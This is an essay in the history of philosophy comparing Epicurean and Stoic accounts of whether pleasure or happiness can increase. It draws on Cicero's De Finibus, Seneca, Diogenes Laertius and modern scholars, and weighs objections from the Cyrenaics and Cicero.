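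The argument therefore depends on the third step, that pleasure grows only as pain shrinks, and Torquatus gives no separate argument for it here. Epicurus comes closest to one when he says that people need pleasure only when its absence pains them. On that view, if the woman were missing some pleasure, she would feel the lack, and she feels none. But he also says that some desires cause no pain when they go unsatisfied, and the desire for cake after a full meal is one of them. So the woman could be missing an enjoyment even though she feels no pain. Epicurus has to hold that an enjoyment whose absence does not hurt adds nothing to the amount of pleasure when it comes. Critics from Cicero onwards have denied this.

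The best defence depends on what Epicurus thought pleasure was. Mitsis argues that he meant the satisfaction of natural needs, and that such a need is either met or not. Once the woman's need for food is met, the cake cannot meet it further. On this reading, the first and third steps have the same source, since there is no state between an unmet need and a met one, and none beyond a met one. But this makes both steps true almost by definition, and the dispute becomes whether having one's needs met counts as pleasure.

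Mitsis also thinks that critics of the first step have a weaker case than they suppose. They appeal to introspection, assuming that people can look inward and find a neutral feeling. But even Sidgwick, who treated pleasure as a feeling, said only that there must in theory be a point where pleasure passes into pain, and left open whether anyone experiences it. Mitsis adds a regress argument. If finding a sensation pleasant means having a second, pleasant feeling alongside it, one can ask whether the second feeling is pleasant too, and so on without end. The regress is a problem for that theory of pleasure, but it gives no positive reason to think that a painless person is enjoying anything.

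### Why Epicurus is not an early Bentham

Mitsis warns against reading Epicurus as a crude version of Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, who proposed to measure pleasures by features such as intensity and duration and then add them up. The comparison is easy to make because Epicurus also tells people to weigh consequences, passing over a pleasure that leads to greater trouble and accepting a pain that leads to greater pleasure. But no surviving text explains how to measure a pleasure, and Epicurus appears indifferent to differences that a Benthamite would want to record. If white bread and brown bread are both available and would both end the woman's hunger, he sees no reason based on pleasure for her to choose one over the other.

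J. C. B. Gosling and C. C. W. Taylor suggested that Epicurus avoided finer calculation of pleasures because constant reckoning makes people anxious. Mitsis replies that Epicurus tells his followers to test every choice and desire against the final end, and promises them confidence as a result. To apply the test, a person considers whether a desire can be satisfied, whether it will stay satisfiable, and whether it will put them at the mercy of luck. A Benthamite would credit a cake with a few extra units of pleasure, but in Epicurus's test the cake matters only if the person comes to depend on it.

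Mitsis illustrates an awkward consequence of this reading of Epicurus with a prisoner on hunger strike whose guards force-feed him. The guards have met his need for food, but few people would say that he is now in a state of pleasure. Mitsis replies on Epicurus's behalf that happiness has to be in a person's own power, so it includes the right attitude to one's satisfactions as well as the satisfactions themselves. That seems a fair reply about happiness, but it is less convincing about pleasure in the flesh, which Epicurus describes only as what follows when the pain of want has gone.

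### Which desires must be satisfied

Epicurus divides desires into three classes to show that almost anyone, not only the rich, can reach the limit of pleasure. Some desires are natural and necessary, whether for happiness, for the body's ease, or for life itself. Others are natural but not necessary. The rest are empty, meaning they arise from false opinion.

In *Principal Doctrines*, Epicurus says that a desire is unnecessary if leaving it unsatisfied brings no pain, and that people can easily dismiss such a desire when its object is hard to get. The woman's desire for food is necessary, because hunger hurts until she eats. Her desire for the honey cake is natural but unnecessary, because going without it would not hurt her. If she then decides that a respectable household must always have honey cakes, and works late every night to afford them, she still wants the same thing, but her desire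 now depends on an opinion. Epicurus allows for this change when he says that a bodily desire rests on empty opinion if someone pursues it eagerly even though leaving it unsatisfied would not hurt.

Only necessary desires cause pain by their nature, and they have limits that people can meet. A certain amount of bread ends hunger, but the desire for wealth or fame has no such limit, like the leaking jar in Plato's *Gorgias*. Epicurus says that natural wealth is limited and easy to obtain, while the wealth people seek because of empty opinion is always out of reach. Wolfsdorf quotes a fragment in which Epicurus thanks nature for making necessary things easy to get and hard things unnecessary.

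Epicurus does not forbid luxury. In the *Letter to Menoeceus* he says that those who need luxury least enjoy it most. The woman can accept the cake so long as she would have been content without it. The danger, as Mitsis describes it, is attachment. If she grows fond of white bread and learns to despise brown, she will suffer on days when only brown is available, and she will have made the limit of pleasure harder to reach without raising it.

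Pain at going without something is not enough to make the desire for it necessary. If it were, a rich man who was distressed when his cook left would have a necessary desire for fine cooking. Epicurus replies that the man's distress comes from his opinion about what he needs and would go if he corrected it. This assumes that there are facts about human needs that do not depend on what a particular person feels. The claim that the limit is easy to reach also assumes fairly ordinary circumstances, since even bread can be hard to get in a famine.

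### The limit for the mind

The woman may finish her bread free of bodily pain and still be miserable because she hears thunder and believes the gods are angry with her. More food will not help. *Principal Doctrines, 18* therefore gives the mind a limit of its own, which it reaches by reasoning about the things that used to cause its greatest fears. Translators disagree over the details. In R. D. Hicks's version, the mind calculates the pleasures themselves and the pains opposed to them, whereas Konstan takes Epicurus to mean the causes of fear. Either way, the flesh arrives at fulfilment naturally, while the mind has to reflect, as Konstan puts it.

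Much of this reflection is about nature. The Epicureans held that everything consists of atoms and empty space, and that the gods neither reward nor punish. The soul breaks up at death, so the dead feel nothing and nothing can be bad for them. Epicurus says that no one can get rid of the greatest fears while still half believing the myths. He would find no fault with dissolute people if their pleasures freed them from fear and taught them the limit of desire. Their mistake is to treat a disturbed mind with food and drink, which cannot remove the cause. Konstan adds that fear of death produces empty desires, because people pile up money and power as though these could prevent death. Understanding nature thus removes both the fear and the desires that grew out of it. It also teaches people that they do not need unlimited time (*Principal Doctrines*, 19–21).

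The remedy has a stopping point. Epicurus says that people would not need natural science if they had no such fears and knew the limits of pain and desire. Once the woman knows that thunder is not a punishment, learning more about clouds may interest her, but it will not make her any calmer. Epicurus also says that in philosophy, unlike other pursuits, enjoyment comes with the learning and not after it, which seems to give knowledge a larger role. But he could treat this enjoyment as he treats the cake, as a variation in a mind already at peace.

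Wolfsdorf thinks that this account leaves out half of what Epicurus meant. Epicurus usually describes the mind's goal negatively, as *ataraxia*, freedom from disturbance. But in a fragment of his lost work *On the Goal*, he says that the highest and most secure joy lies in a well-built condition of the flesh and a trustworthy expectation about it, for people able to reason it out. Such an expectation is a belief about the future, which is more than an absence of worry. To this positive side of the goal, Wolfsdorf adds an understanding of Epicurean doctrine and gratitude for past goods, which another fragment mentions alongside expectation and bodily pleasure. He suggests that the negative descriptions are common because most of the surviving texts are summaries, which Epicurus wrote to rid people of false beliefs and empty desires.

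If Wolfsdorf is right, the limit is more attractive but harder to explain. Fear clearly reaches its minimum when it is gone, but there is no equally obvious point at which someone could not be more grateful or have more to be grateful for. Epicurus might say that people either have secure gratitude or lack it, as with secure expectation, but the fragments do not settle this.

Epicurus's own death raises a further difficulty. In a letter that Wolfsdorf quotes, he writes that the disease in his bladder and stomach is as severe as ever, but that he sets against it his joy in remembering past conversations, and he calls the day blessed. By the standard of *Principal Doctrines, 3*, a man in such pain has not reached the limit of pleasure. Wolfsdorf notes that the letter suggests bodily health may not be required after all. Konstan treats a similar Epicurean claim, that a wise person can be happy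 even on the rack, as polemical exaggeration. Konstan's explanation seems better if the limit is still to mean the removal of all pain.

### Two kinds of pleasure

The limit belongs to one of two kinds of pleasure that Epicurus distinguished in another lost work, *On Choice*. Diogenes Laertius preserves one sentence of it (X.136). In that sentence, Epicurus calls freedom from disturbance (*ataraxia*) and freedom from bodily pain (*aponia*) *katastematic* pleasures, usually explained as pleasures of being in a settled state. Joy and good cheer involve movement and activity, and scholars call such pleasures *kinetic*. Editors disagree about the grammar of the second half of Epicurus's sentence.

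Cicero fills the gap with an example about drinking. Quenching one's thirst is a pleasure in motion (kinetic), while having quenched it is a stable pleasure (katastematic). So eating the bread gives the woman kinetic pleasure, being full gives her katastematic pleasure, and the cake gives her kinetic pleasure again. The limit applies only to katastematic pleasure. Arenson shows why Cicero thought this view incoherent. Epicurus also wrote that he could not conceive of the good without the pleasures of taste, sex, hearing and sight. If all of these are kinetic and the highest good is a state without pain, he seems to have both included them in the good and excluded them from it.

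Mitsis accepts the division and sharpens it. He holds that the two kinds of pleasure cannot be measured against each other, and that kinetic pleasures give a person no rational grounds for preferring one course to another. The limit then applies to whether a person's needs are met, and the cake cannot raise her pleasure because it isn't measured on that scale. This explains why a life without luxuries is safe from luck. But Mitsis concludes that, for Epicurus, having a tooth pulled with an anaesthetic would be no more pleasant overall than having it pulled without one. That is hard to reconcile with *Principal Doctrines, 3*, where pleasure reaches its limit only when pain is removed.

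Konstan once held that eating is a kinetic pleasure, but he later gave up this view. He now holds that pain is a state of lack and pleasure is the opposite state, so neither is a process. When a hungry woman is halfway through her bread, the full part of her stomach gives her pleasure and the empty part gives her pain. Her pleasure rises with each mouthful until no pain remains. The limit applies to this healthy state, which can be partial before it reaches its maximum. Kinetic pleasures are only the unneeded extras, such as the taste of cake, a sweet smell, music or a happy thought.

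Konstan's reading suits the words "magnitude" and "increase" better than Mitsis's all-or-nothing one. It also fits Diogenes Laertius's report, in *Vitae philosophorum* (trans. R. D. Hicks, 1925), that one of two kinds of happiness admits addition and subtraction of pleasures. Its weak point is that Konstan describes kinetic pleasures as something over and above the healthy state, so he has to explain why a surplus of pleasure does not make the total greater. His answer, that people can take such pleasures or leave them, shows that they are unnecessary, but not that they add nothing.

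Gosling and Taylor, in *The Greeks on Pleasure* (1982), avoid this problem by not counting the taste of cake as a kinetic pleasure. As Arenson reports their view, only the pleasures of returning to a natural condition are kinetic, and *aponia* is a condition of sensory pleasure with no pain mixed in, rather than one without sensation. The limit of pleasure is then a limit of purity. Once the woman's pleasure has no pain in it, nothing can make it purer, and it is equally pure whether or not she tastes the cake. Epicurus's remark about taste and hearing then no longer creates a contradiction, since a painless life includes such pleasures.

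Arenson builds on this by arguing that Epicurus understood all pleasure in terms of an organism's natural functioning, as the organism perceives it. Kinetic pleasure is the perceived return to that functioning, as when the woman eats while hungry. Katastematic pleasure is the functioning itself, and includes everyday sensory pleasures such as taste whenever they involve no pain. The cake therefore gives her a pleasure of the highest kind, but so did sitting contentedly before it arrived. The limit applies to healthy functioning, and a new taste exercises a healthy palate in a new way without making it healthier. This reading makes the clearest sense of "varied", but it does less to explain why a person who uses her senses more fully does not have more of this pleasure, a question Aristotle would have pressed.

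Boris Nikolsky, in *Epicurus on Pleasure* (2001), doubts that Epicurus distinguished two kinds of pleasure. On Arenson's account of his position, Epicurus thought of pleasure as the effect of some force that brings an organism into its natural state, so eating and being full are aspects of one pleasure. Pleasure then reaches its limit when restoration is complete. This fits the bread example very well but the cake example less well, because a woman who is already full has nothing to restore, yet *Principal Doctrines, 18* still allows her a varied pleasure.

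Wolfsdorf translates "katastematic" as "constitutional" because of how the Greek word is formed. Greek nouns ending in *-sis* usually name a process and those ending in *-ma* its result. Plato had described pleasure as a *katastasis*, a process that brings a creature back to its nature, but Epicurus chose *katastema*, the constitution that results. Constitutional pleasure comes from a body and mind in good order. It usually lasts because a sound constitution lasts, not because the word means "stable". On this account, the limit of pleasure applies to how well a person is constituted. A full stomach is only a small part of that, so a woman who has eaten but cannot trust that there will be food tomorrow has not yet reached the limit.

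## The Stoics: virtue is a perfection and has no degrees

Unlike Epicurus, the Stoics denied that happiness comes in amounts. They held that happiness consists in living virtuously, because virtue is the only good. They defined virtue as reason in full agreement with itself and with nature, which a person either has or lacks, so neither virtue nor happiness has degrees.

The fullest surviving defence is in Book III of Cicero's *De Finibus*, where Cato the Younger, a Roman senator of Cicero's own time, speaks for the Stoics. Brunner (2010), in *Totas Paginas Commovere?*, argues that the outlook behind Cicero's attack on the Stoics in Book IV also distorted his exposition in Book III, which modern readers often treat as reliable. Scholars trace much of the attack to Antiochus of Ascalon, a philosopher who claimed to revive the teaching of Plato's early successors. Readers can partly check Cato's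 account against Seneca and Diogenes Laertius.

### How people arrive at the idea of the good

Cato begins with newborn animals, which are attached to themselves and to whatever preserves them. Infants want what keeps them healthy before they have felt any pleasure or pain, so pleasure is not the first thing they seek. The Stoics call things that accord with nature, such as health and sound limbs, "valuable". A child takes them by instinct. Later he selects them because it is appropriate to do so, then by settled habit, and finally with fully consistent reason.

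The good appears only at this last stage (III.20–21). The person notices the order in his own conduct and comes to value it far more than the things he was originally trying to get. Cato compares him to a man who becomes fonder of a new friend than of the person who introduced them. Similarly, a boy might learn to count to keep track of his marbles, and grow up to care about mathematics and not at all about marbles.

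At III.33–34 Cato says that the mind reaches the notion of the good by inference from the things that accord with nature. He accepts the definition of Diogenes of Babylon, a Stoic of the second century BCE, that the good is what is by nature perfect. Diogenes Laertius reports a fuller version, "the natural perfection of a rational being". Cato insists that the good differs in kind from valuable things, so no amount of value ever becomes good. People recognise the good by its own character, he says, as they recognise honey by its own flavour and not by comparing it with other sweet things.

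Honey is a poor example for Cato's purpose, since one honey can be sweeter than another. It shows that people can identify something without comparing it to other things, but that thing may still have degrees. Cato's account of how people develop supports him better. If people reached the idea of the good by imagining more and more health, they would arrive at a very large amount of value. On Cato's account, they instead reason from the things they select to the way they select them, and good order in selecting is not a larger quantity of the things selected.

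### Why only virtue is good

Someone could accept this difference in kind and still think that health is a lesser good. Cato therefore argues that nothing except virtue is good. Whatever is good is praiseworthy, he says, and whatever is praiseworthy is honourable, so whatever is good is honourable (III.27). He expects opponents to deny the first premise, and defends it by arguing that the good is desirable, the desirable is pleasing, the pleasing is esteemed, and the esteemed is praiseworthy. The step from pleasing to esteemed looks weakest, since a man may be very pleased with his good digestion without esteeming himself for it. The argument succeeds only if "good" already means something that is to a person's credit, which is what the Stoics had to prove.

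Diogenes Laertius preserves a better argument. Just as what is hot warms and does not chill, what is good benefits and does not harm. Wealth and health do no more good than harm, because people can use them badly as well as well. Good health, for example, is as useful to a burglar as to a doctor.

An opponent can answer that health may still be good for people who use it well. The Stoics would say that even then only the use is good. But a skilled cook makes a better dinner from fresh fish than from stale fish, so the fish contributes something, even though the cook's skill kept it from being wasted. To hold their position, the Stoics have to judge a life the way we judge the cook, by skill, rather than the way we judge the dinner.

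In Cicero's *De Finibus* (III.24), Cato compares wisdom to acting and dancing and contrasts it with medicine and seamanship. A pilot steers in order to arrive safely, whereas a dancer aims only to dance well. At III.32 he adds that a wise action is complete from the moment it begins, so we should judge it by how it starts and not by whether it succeeds. Aristotle would have agreed that virtuous activity is its own end, but not that the quality of a life depends on it alone.

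The Stoics' other argument concerns courage (III.29). Nobody can despise pain while thinking it an evil, so if pain is an evil, nobody can be truly brave. In his sixty-sixth letter to Lucilius, *On Various Aspects of Virtue*, Seneca answers the objection that a brave person may think pain very bad and still worth bearing. He argues that an honourable act must be wholly willing, and that a person who regards the obstacles as evils acts with a divided mind, because the appearance of right draws him one way and the suspicion of evil pulls him back. If health and safety were goods, virtue would sometimes require people to sacrifice one good for another, and the best person would have something to regret.

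Not all Stoics accepted this view. Diogenes Laertius reports that Panaetius and Posidonius, leading Stoics of the second and first centuries BCE, said that a good life also needs health, strength and some means of living. He also reports that Posidonius counted wealth and health among the goods.

### Straight or crooked

Even if virtue is the only good, happiness could still grow if virtue had degrees. The Stoics denied that it does. According to Diogenes Laertius, they said that just as a stick is either straight or crooked, a man is either just or unjust, with no degrees of justice in between. Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, held that moral improvement is a state between virtue and vice. For the Stoics, a person who is improving is still in a state of vice.

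Cato says at III.48 that a drowning man just below the surface can no more breathe than one at the bottom, and that a puppy about to open its eyes is as blind as one just born. Likewise, someone who has made progress towards virtue is as miserable as someone who has made none. Faults are equal for the same reason. Chrysippus and Zeno held that a man a hundred furlongs from Canopus, a town on the Egyptian coast, and a man one furlong away are equally not in Canopus.

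These comparisons illustrate the doctrine but do not give a reason to believe it. The Stoics' reason was that virtue is a harmonious disposition that makes the whole of a life consistent. It would be odd to call a merchant nine-tenths just if he kept all his promises except those to people too weak to complain. The exception shows that he kept the others out of self-interest, so he was not just at all, even when he paid what he owed. Similarly, a contradiction among a mathematician's axioms makes every theorem he derives from them unreliable. The Stoics also held that whoever has one virtue has them all, since the virtues share the same principles.

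But the merchant is an easy case for the Stoics. A woman who is fair, generous and clear-headed but terrified of dogs has a fault that seems to leave the rest of her character sound. The Stoics would have to say that her fear involves a false belief about what is evil, and that the same belief would eventually affect other parts of her character. That might be true of some faults, but it is a psychological claim, and the comparison with a stick cannot establish it.

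Cicero attacks the illustrations in Book IV of *De Finibus*, calling them "no similes at all". He says that when several people are struggling up from deep water, those near the surface are closer to breathing, but on Stoic principles their progress is useless if none of them can breathe yet. He adds that Plato, who had not reached wisdom as the Stoics defined it, would then be as blind as Phalaris, a tyrant notorious for cruelty.

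The Stoics had an answer to the charge that progress is useless. Although the swimmer in Cicero's example cannot breathe until he surfaces, he can get closer to the surface and has every reason to do so. Diogenes Laertius also lists moral improvement among the things that Stoics thought worth preferring for their own sake. Progress therefore has value, although it does not make anyone less miserable. This makes the doctrine consistent, but Cicero's example is no less embarrassing, because the Stoics thought sages extremely rare. On their view, nearly everyone who makes progress will die without ever having become less miserable. At least two later Stoics, Heraclides of Tarsus and Athenodorus, gave up the claim that all faults are equal.

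### The equality of goods

The Stoics held that all goods lack degrees, not only virtue as a state of character. Diogenes Laertius reports their view that all goods are equal and that each is desirable in the highest degree, with "no lowering or heightening of intensity". Seneca's letter is largely a defence of this claim. He begins with a conversation he had with an old schoolfriend, Claranus, whose feeble body has not affected his mind. They asked how goods that people pray for, such as joy and peace, could be equal to goods that people hope never to need, such as endurance under torture.

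Seneca answers that virtue is the same in joy and under torture, and only its circumstances differ. Scipio was great when he besieged the Spanish town of Numantia, and so were the defenders who killed themselves to avoid surrender. When senators vote for a motion, nobody can say that one agrees with it more than another, and goods are equal in the same way because they all agree with nature. Given the choice, Seneca would still seek joy and avoid pain, since joy accords with nature and pain does not, but he thinks a person can meet both equally well.

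Seneca doesn't keep to this position throughout. Near the end he says that if any goods could be greater than others, he would rank the harsh ones higher, because overcoming difficulties is a greater achievement than moderating joy. He then praises Mucius, the legendary Roman who held his hand in a fire before an enemy king, and asks why he should not think this good greater than goods that fortune has never tested. The "if" keeps Seneca formally consistent, but the passage suggests that even a committed Stoic found it natural to think virtue achieves more in some lives than in others.

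### From "perfect" to "cannot increase"

Seneca also gives a general argument that virtue cannot increase. Nothing is "straighter than the straight" or truer than the truth, and nothing perfect can become more perfect. If something could be added to virtue, virtue must have had a defect, because "the ability to increase is proof that a thing is still imperfect". For support he cites Epicurus, whose highest goods also do not increase once they are complete, just as a perfectly clear sky cannot become clearer.

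The argument is sound for straightness, because "straight" means having no bend, and nothing can have less than no bend. But sticks have other features that vary in degree, such as length and the quality of the wood. Some of these may matter to the person who wants a stick, so one straight stick isn't necessarily as good as any other.

The same question arises about a life. If a woman is perfectly just, her life could not become more just, but it might become better in some other respect, such as friendship or health. The Stoics reply that nothing else about her life is good, so it could not become better in any other respect. That reply is consistent, but the argument then depends on virtue being the only good as well as on its being perfect. If even one thing besides virtue were good, a perfectly virtuous life could improve, just as varnish can improve a perfectly straight stick.

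Even someone who accepts that virtue is the only good faces a difficulty. Seneca's principle fits additions that supply something missing, as when a poet adds the last line to an unfinished sonnet. But a second sonnet adds to the poet's work without showing any defect in the first. Cato nevertheless says that even multiplying genuine goods does not make a life happier (III.43), so he needs a reason to treat a life as one poem rather than a collection.

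The Stoics used proportion to explain why happiness cannot increase. According to Diogenes Laertius, they called the perfect good beautiful because it has all the factors that nature requires, or because it has perfect proportion. Doubling the size of a well-proportioned statue would not improve its proportions. If happiness is a matter of how the parts of a life fit together, then a life whose parts fit together perfectly is completely happy, whatever its scale. On this account, happiness is like the validity of a proof, which does not increase with the number of steps. Cato applies similar reasoning to time, comparing the good to timeliness, which does not grow by lasting longer.

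This is the strongest form of the Stoic case, but one faultless life may still contain more than another. A nursery tune and a fugue can both be free of wrong notes, yet most musicians would say that the fugue is the greater achievement. Similarly, two people can both avoid contradiction though one understands far more than the other. The Stoics partly admitted the difference. Cato says at III.48 that the virtues cannot increase in degree but can in a sense be "expanded and widened in scope", which the translator, H. Rackham, takes to mean that people can exercise them on a larger or smaller scale. A magistrate who reforms an unjust law and a neighbour who fairly settles a quarrel over a fence are equally just, though the magistrate's justice affects more people. Aristotle thought that greater and nobler deeds mattered to happiness. The Stoics had to say that scale makes no difference to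 it, and their argument from perfection does not prove this, because it assumes that freedom from fault is the thing to measure.

Seneca also argues that all goods are equal, because reason is a portion of the divine spirit set in a human body and divine things do not differ in rank. This argument would remove the difficulty about scale, but only for readers who accept Stoic theology. It implies that a wise human being is a god's equal in virtue, which the Stoics were willing to say.

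### Things that are indifferent but worth selecting

The Stoics call everything that is neither virtue nor vice "indifferent", including life, health, pleasure, strength, wealth and reputation, along with their opposites. Diogenes Laertius distinguishes two senses of the word. In one sense, a thing is indifferent if nobody is inclined toward or away from it, such as having an odd or even number of hairs on one's head. Health and wealth are indifferent only in the other sense, that a person can be happy or miserable with or without them. People are drawn to them, and the Stoics thought this reasonable.

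Indifferent things with positive value are "preferred", and those with negative value, such as illness and poverty, are "rejected". A thing can be preferred for its own sake, as natural ability is, for what it brings, as wealth is, or for both reasons, as strength and sound senses are. Cato explains that Zeno took the term from royal courts, where people speak of promoting officials but not the king. Virtue, like the king, should therefore not be called "preferred". Ancient critics compared Zeno to a man with sour wine that he could sell neither as wine nor as vinegar, because Zeno's preferred things were neither good nor truly indifferent.

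Ariston of Chios, an early Stoic, thought the school should drop the distinction. Diogenes Laertius reports that he recognised no differences among indifferent things and compared the wise man to a good actor who plays a king or a commoner equally well. Cato objects that if only virtue gave people grounds for choosing, life would fall into confusion and wisdom would have no task (III.50). A wise man at dinner has to choose what to eat, and the belief that only virtue is good gives him no reason to choose bread over a poisonous mushroom.

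Preferred things raise again the question of addition that troubled Aristotle. If health is worth having, a virtuous life with health seems better than one without it. Cato accepts this reasoning for genuine goods, saying that if wisdom and health were both desirable, the two together would be more desirable than wisdom alone. But health merely has value, so it does not follow that wisdom with health is worth more than wisdom alone (III.44). The Stoics assumed that wisdom passes the test of addition, which pleasure had failed in Plato and Aristotle, and concluded that health is not a good. This explains why a fig may be worth eating without making a happy life more choiceworthy, which Aristotle could not easily explain.

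Cato's next illustrations seem to contradict this, because they suggest that bodily advantages add a tiny amount to happiness, though the doctrine allows no addition at all. He says that virtue eclipses these advantages as the sun eclipses a lamp, and he compares them to a drop of honey in the Aegean, sixpence added to the riches of Croesus, and one step on the road to India (III.45). But the sixpence does make Croesus richer, and the step does bring the traveller nearer to India. Enough steps would get him there, so on this model enough health ought to make a noticeable difference to happiness.

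Of Cato's four illustrations, the lamp is the easiest to defend. A man reading at noon sees no better when someone lights a lamp beside him, because the sun already gives him all the light he needs. The other three are harder to defend because they put virtue and health on a single scale, though far apart. Perhaps Cato means them as a concession for the sake of argument, so that even opponents who insist on one scale must admit that the difference health makes is negligible. Cicero had some reason to make the Stoics sound this way, since he went on to argue that they differed from the Peripatetics mostly in vocabulary. But Seneca, who was defending the school, uses the image of the sun too. Cato's plain statement just before the illustrations, that bodily advantages are no part of happiness at all, is a better guide to the doctrine.

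### What selecting health achieves

If health adds nothing to happiness, it is hard to see why a wise person should try to get it. Cato answers by comparing the wise person to an archer who does everything he can to aim straight (III.22). The archer's end is to do all this, and hitting the mark is something to select but not to desire. With this comparison, Cato wants to rebut the charge that the Stoics have two ultimate ends, virtue and getting the things that accord with nature.

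Kidd (1955), in *The Relation of Stoic Intermediates to the Summum Bonum*, says that for the Stoics virtue itself "lay in choice exercised among" the preferred things and their opposites. Health and wealth are then the material on which wisdom works. Kidd cites Epictetus, who compares such things to the ball in a ball game. The players do not value the ball and would happily use another, but nobody can play well without trying hard to catch it. A preferred thing therefore gives a person a real reason to act, although succeeding is not what makes the person happy.

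It also matters how and why someone selects. Kidd cites another of Seneca's letters, in which a man sits at the bedside of a sick friend. People approve until they learn that he is hoping for a legacy. The act is the same, but now he is a vulture waiting for a corpse. Cicero makes a similar point about returning money held in trust. Returning it is an appropriate act, which a foolish person can perform as well as a wise one, but returning it on principle is a right action, which only the wise achieve.

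The rules of a game determine what counts as playing well, but people could have agreed on different rules. The comparison with games therefore doesn't explain why, if health makes no difference to happiness, wisdom consists in selecting health rather than selecting illness with equal skill and consistency. The Stoics answered that nature, not human agreement, determines what people should select, but scholars disagree about what they meant by nature. Brunner reports that most scholars now read Stoic ethics as "cosmic". On this reading, a rational order governs the universe, human natures are parts of it, and a person who selects health is cooperating with that order. Chrysippus's statement that individual natures are parts of the nature of the whole supports this reading. Brunner contrasts it with Julia Annas's "heterodox" reading, which does not base Stoic ethics on cosmology, and notes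 that the cosmic order has no significant role in Cato's central argument.

Each reading has a problem. If the reasons come from the order of the universe, someone who does not believe in such an order has no explanation of why health is worth selecting. If they come only from human nature, the Stoics have to explain why being born wanting health gives a wise adult a reason to pursue it once he has learned that it is not a good. Cato's story of development may help, since wisdom grows out of those first attachments and organises them, but it doesn't show that a wise person must keep acting on them.

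The doctrine also changes what it means to help other people. Diogenes Laertius reports that for the Stoics, to benefit someone is to move or sustain them in accordance with virtue. A doctor who cures a fever therefore does not benefit her patient in the strict sense. She has done what was appropriate, and he has regained something of value, but his happiness or misery is unchanged. A Stoic can describe what she did and her other reasons for doing it, but cannot say, as most people would, that she treated him for his own good.

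The Stoics applied the same reasoning to the decision whether to go on living. Cato says that all practical deliberation deals with indifferent things, including the choice between life and death (III.60–61). A wise man who has mostly things contrary to nature, such as incurable illness, may appropriately end his life even though he is completely happy. A fool who has mostly things in accordance with nature should stay alive even though he is miserable.

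## Is freedom from pain really the greatest pleasure?

The Stoic limit on happiness depends on the claim that only virtue is good, while the Epicurean limit depends on the claim that nobody can have more pleasure than a person without pain. Critics have objected that painlessness is not a pleasure at all, and that even if it is one, a person can add other pleasures to it. An Epicurean needs to answer both objections, but some good answers to the first make the second harder to answer.

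### The condition of someone asleep

The Cyrenaics, the rival hedonists who followed Aristippus of Cyrene, held that pleasure is a smooth motion and pain a rough one. A person without pain is in neither kind of motion. According to Diogenes Laertius (II.89), they concluded that removing pain does not produce pleasure, just as the absence of pleasure is not pain. They compared painlessness to the condition of someone asleep. *The Pleasures of Tranquillity* (Voorhoeve 2021) cites a ruder version from the early Christian writer Clement of Alexandria, in which the Cyrenaics call it the condition of a dead man.

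The argument begins from a definition that Epicurus rejected. According to Diogenes Laertius, he recognised pleasure at rest as well as pleasure in motion. The comparison with sleep still raises a difficulty for him. He can reply that pleasure requires awareness of one's condition, which a sleeper lacks. But the Cyrenaics can ask what the waking person is aware of. If a man lies awake with no pain and nothing on his mind, being awake makes his condition pleasant only if it already contains something pleasant for him to notice.

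The Cyrenaics give little support to the view that pleasure can increase without limit. Diogenes Laertius reports that they thought no pleasure more pleasant than another (II.87). On that view, a person can have more pleasures but not more pleasant ones.

### Cicero's three states

In Book II of *De Finibus*, Cicero answers Torquatus, the Epicurean spokesman, in his own person. He begins by asking for a definition of pleasure. Either Epicurus does not know what pleasure is, he says, or nobody else does, because everyone uses the word for an agreeable movement of the senses. He then distinguishes three states (II.16): a man at a banquet is in pleasure, a man under torture is in pain, and he and Torquatus, talking together, are in neither. He also quotes a line of verse for each state. In the first a speaker is beside himself with joy, in the second a speaker is in torment, and in the third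 a man merely remarks that he and his listener have not known each other long.

Torquatus replies that everyone who is free from pain is in pleasure, and in the greatest pleasure. Cicero asks whether a man who is not thirsty gets the same pleasure from mixing wine for a thirsty man as the thirsty man gets from drinking it. Torquatus says he has had enough of such questions, and Cicero moves on.

An Epicurean could have answered that the man mixing the wine has more pleasure than the drinker until the drinker's thirst is gone. If pleasure rises as a lack is filled, as Konstan thinks Epicurus held, the drinker's pleasure grows with each mouthful and reaches the other man's level only at the end. This answer is consistent, but it implies that someone who wanted pleasure should prefer mixing the wine to drinking it thirstily, which very few people would believe.

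Cicero also argues from symmetry (II.28) that if having no pain is the greatest pleasure, having no pleasure should be the greatest pain, which it plainly is not. This objection is weaker, because Torquatus has already said that pain does not automatically follow when a pleasure ends. When music stops, for example, an Epicurean who feels no pain still has the pleasure of painlessness. He would have no pleasure at all only if he lost that too, and then he would be in pain.

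Cicero makes a better argument when he mentions Hieronymus of Rhodes, who agreed that freedom from pain is the highest good but denied that it is pleasure. When Torquatus asks whether anything could be more delightful than freedom from pain, Cicero replies that even if nothing were preferable to it, it would not follow that it is pleasure. Epicurus could therefore keep his limit by following Hieronymus, but he would have to give up hedonism.

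He would also lose his main evidence that pleasure is the good, namely that every animal seeks it from birth. Cicero asks which pleasure a crying baby wants (II.31–32). If it wants pleasure in motion, then our first natural desire is not for what Epicurus calls the highest pleasure. If it wants the pleasure of rest, then it only wants to be rid of something bad, and Cicero doubts that the mere absence of something bad can attract anyone. An Epicurean may say that the baby wants milk because hunger hurts, and stops when it is full. That explains why the baby wants milk, but not why it still reaches for a rattle when it has just been fed.

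### What a tranquil person enjoys

Voorhoeve tries to answer the Cyrenaics by describing five pleasures of a life without pain or anxiety. Tranquil people can be glad of their health and of the fears they no longer have. Part of this gladness comes from knowing that others are less lucky, but it does not require wishing them ill. He compares it to the joy of a woman whose pregnancy is going well, which comes partly from knowing how risky pregnancies often are. Tranquil people can also be proud of having reached this condition through their own reasoning. They feel secure because their important desires are unlikely to be frustrated, and they enjoy a sense of control, which psychologists have linked to self-esteem and resilience. Finally, since no worry distracts them, they can be fully absorbed in whatever they are doing.

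This is a good reply to the remark about the dead man, who enjoys none of these things. It also helps answer Cicero's complaint that Epicurus first tells people to seek pleasure and then says they do not need it once they are free from pain. If Voorhoeve is right, people who are free from pain already have a good deal of pleasure.

It does not show that they have the greatest possible pleasure. Gladness and pride seem to come in degrees, and someone who has escaped a severe fear may be gladder than someone who has escaped a mild one. Voorhoeve also says that tranquillity makes innocent pleasures more enjoyable. But if a tranquil person enjoys a good dinner more than a worried person does, the dinner seems to add to the tranquil person's pleasure too.

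Voorhoeve admits that his reasons for ranking the tranquil life highest are not purely hedonic. He imagines a credulous person who has peace of mind because he believes, without good reason, that the gods love him, and who by chance lives pleasantly and dies happy. Voorhoeve thinks this life is good but not excellent, because the person's peace of mind does not come from understanding the world. Since the credulous person and the Epicurean may enjoy themselves equally, Voorhoeve is defending tranquillity as part of the best life, rather than painlessness as the most intense or greatest enjoyment.

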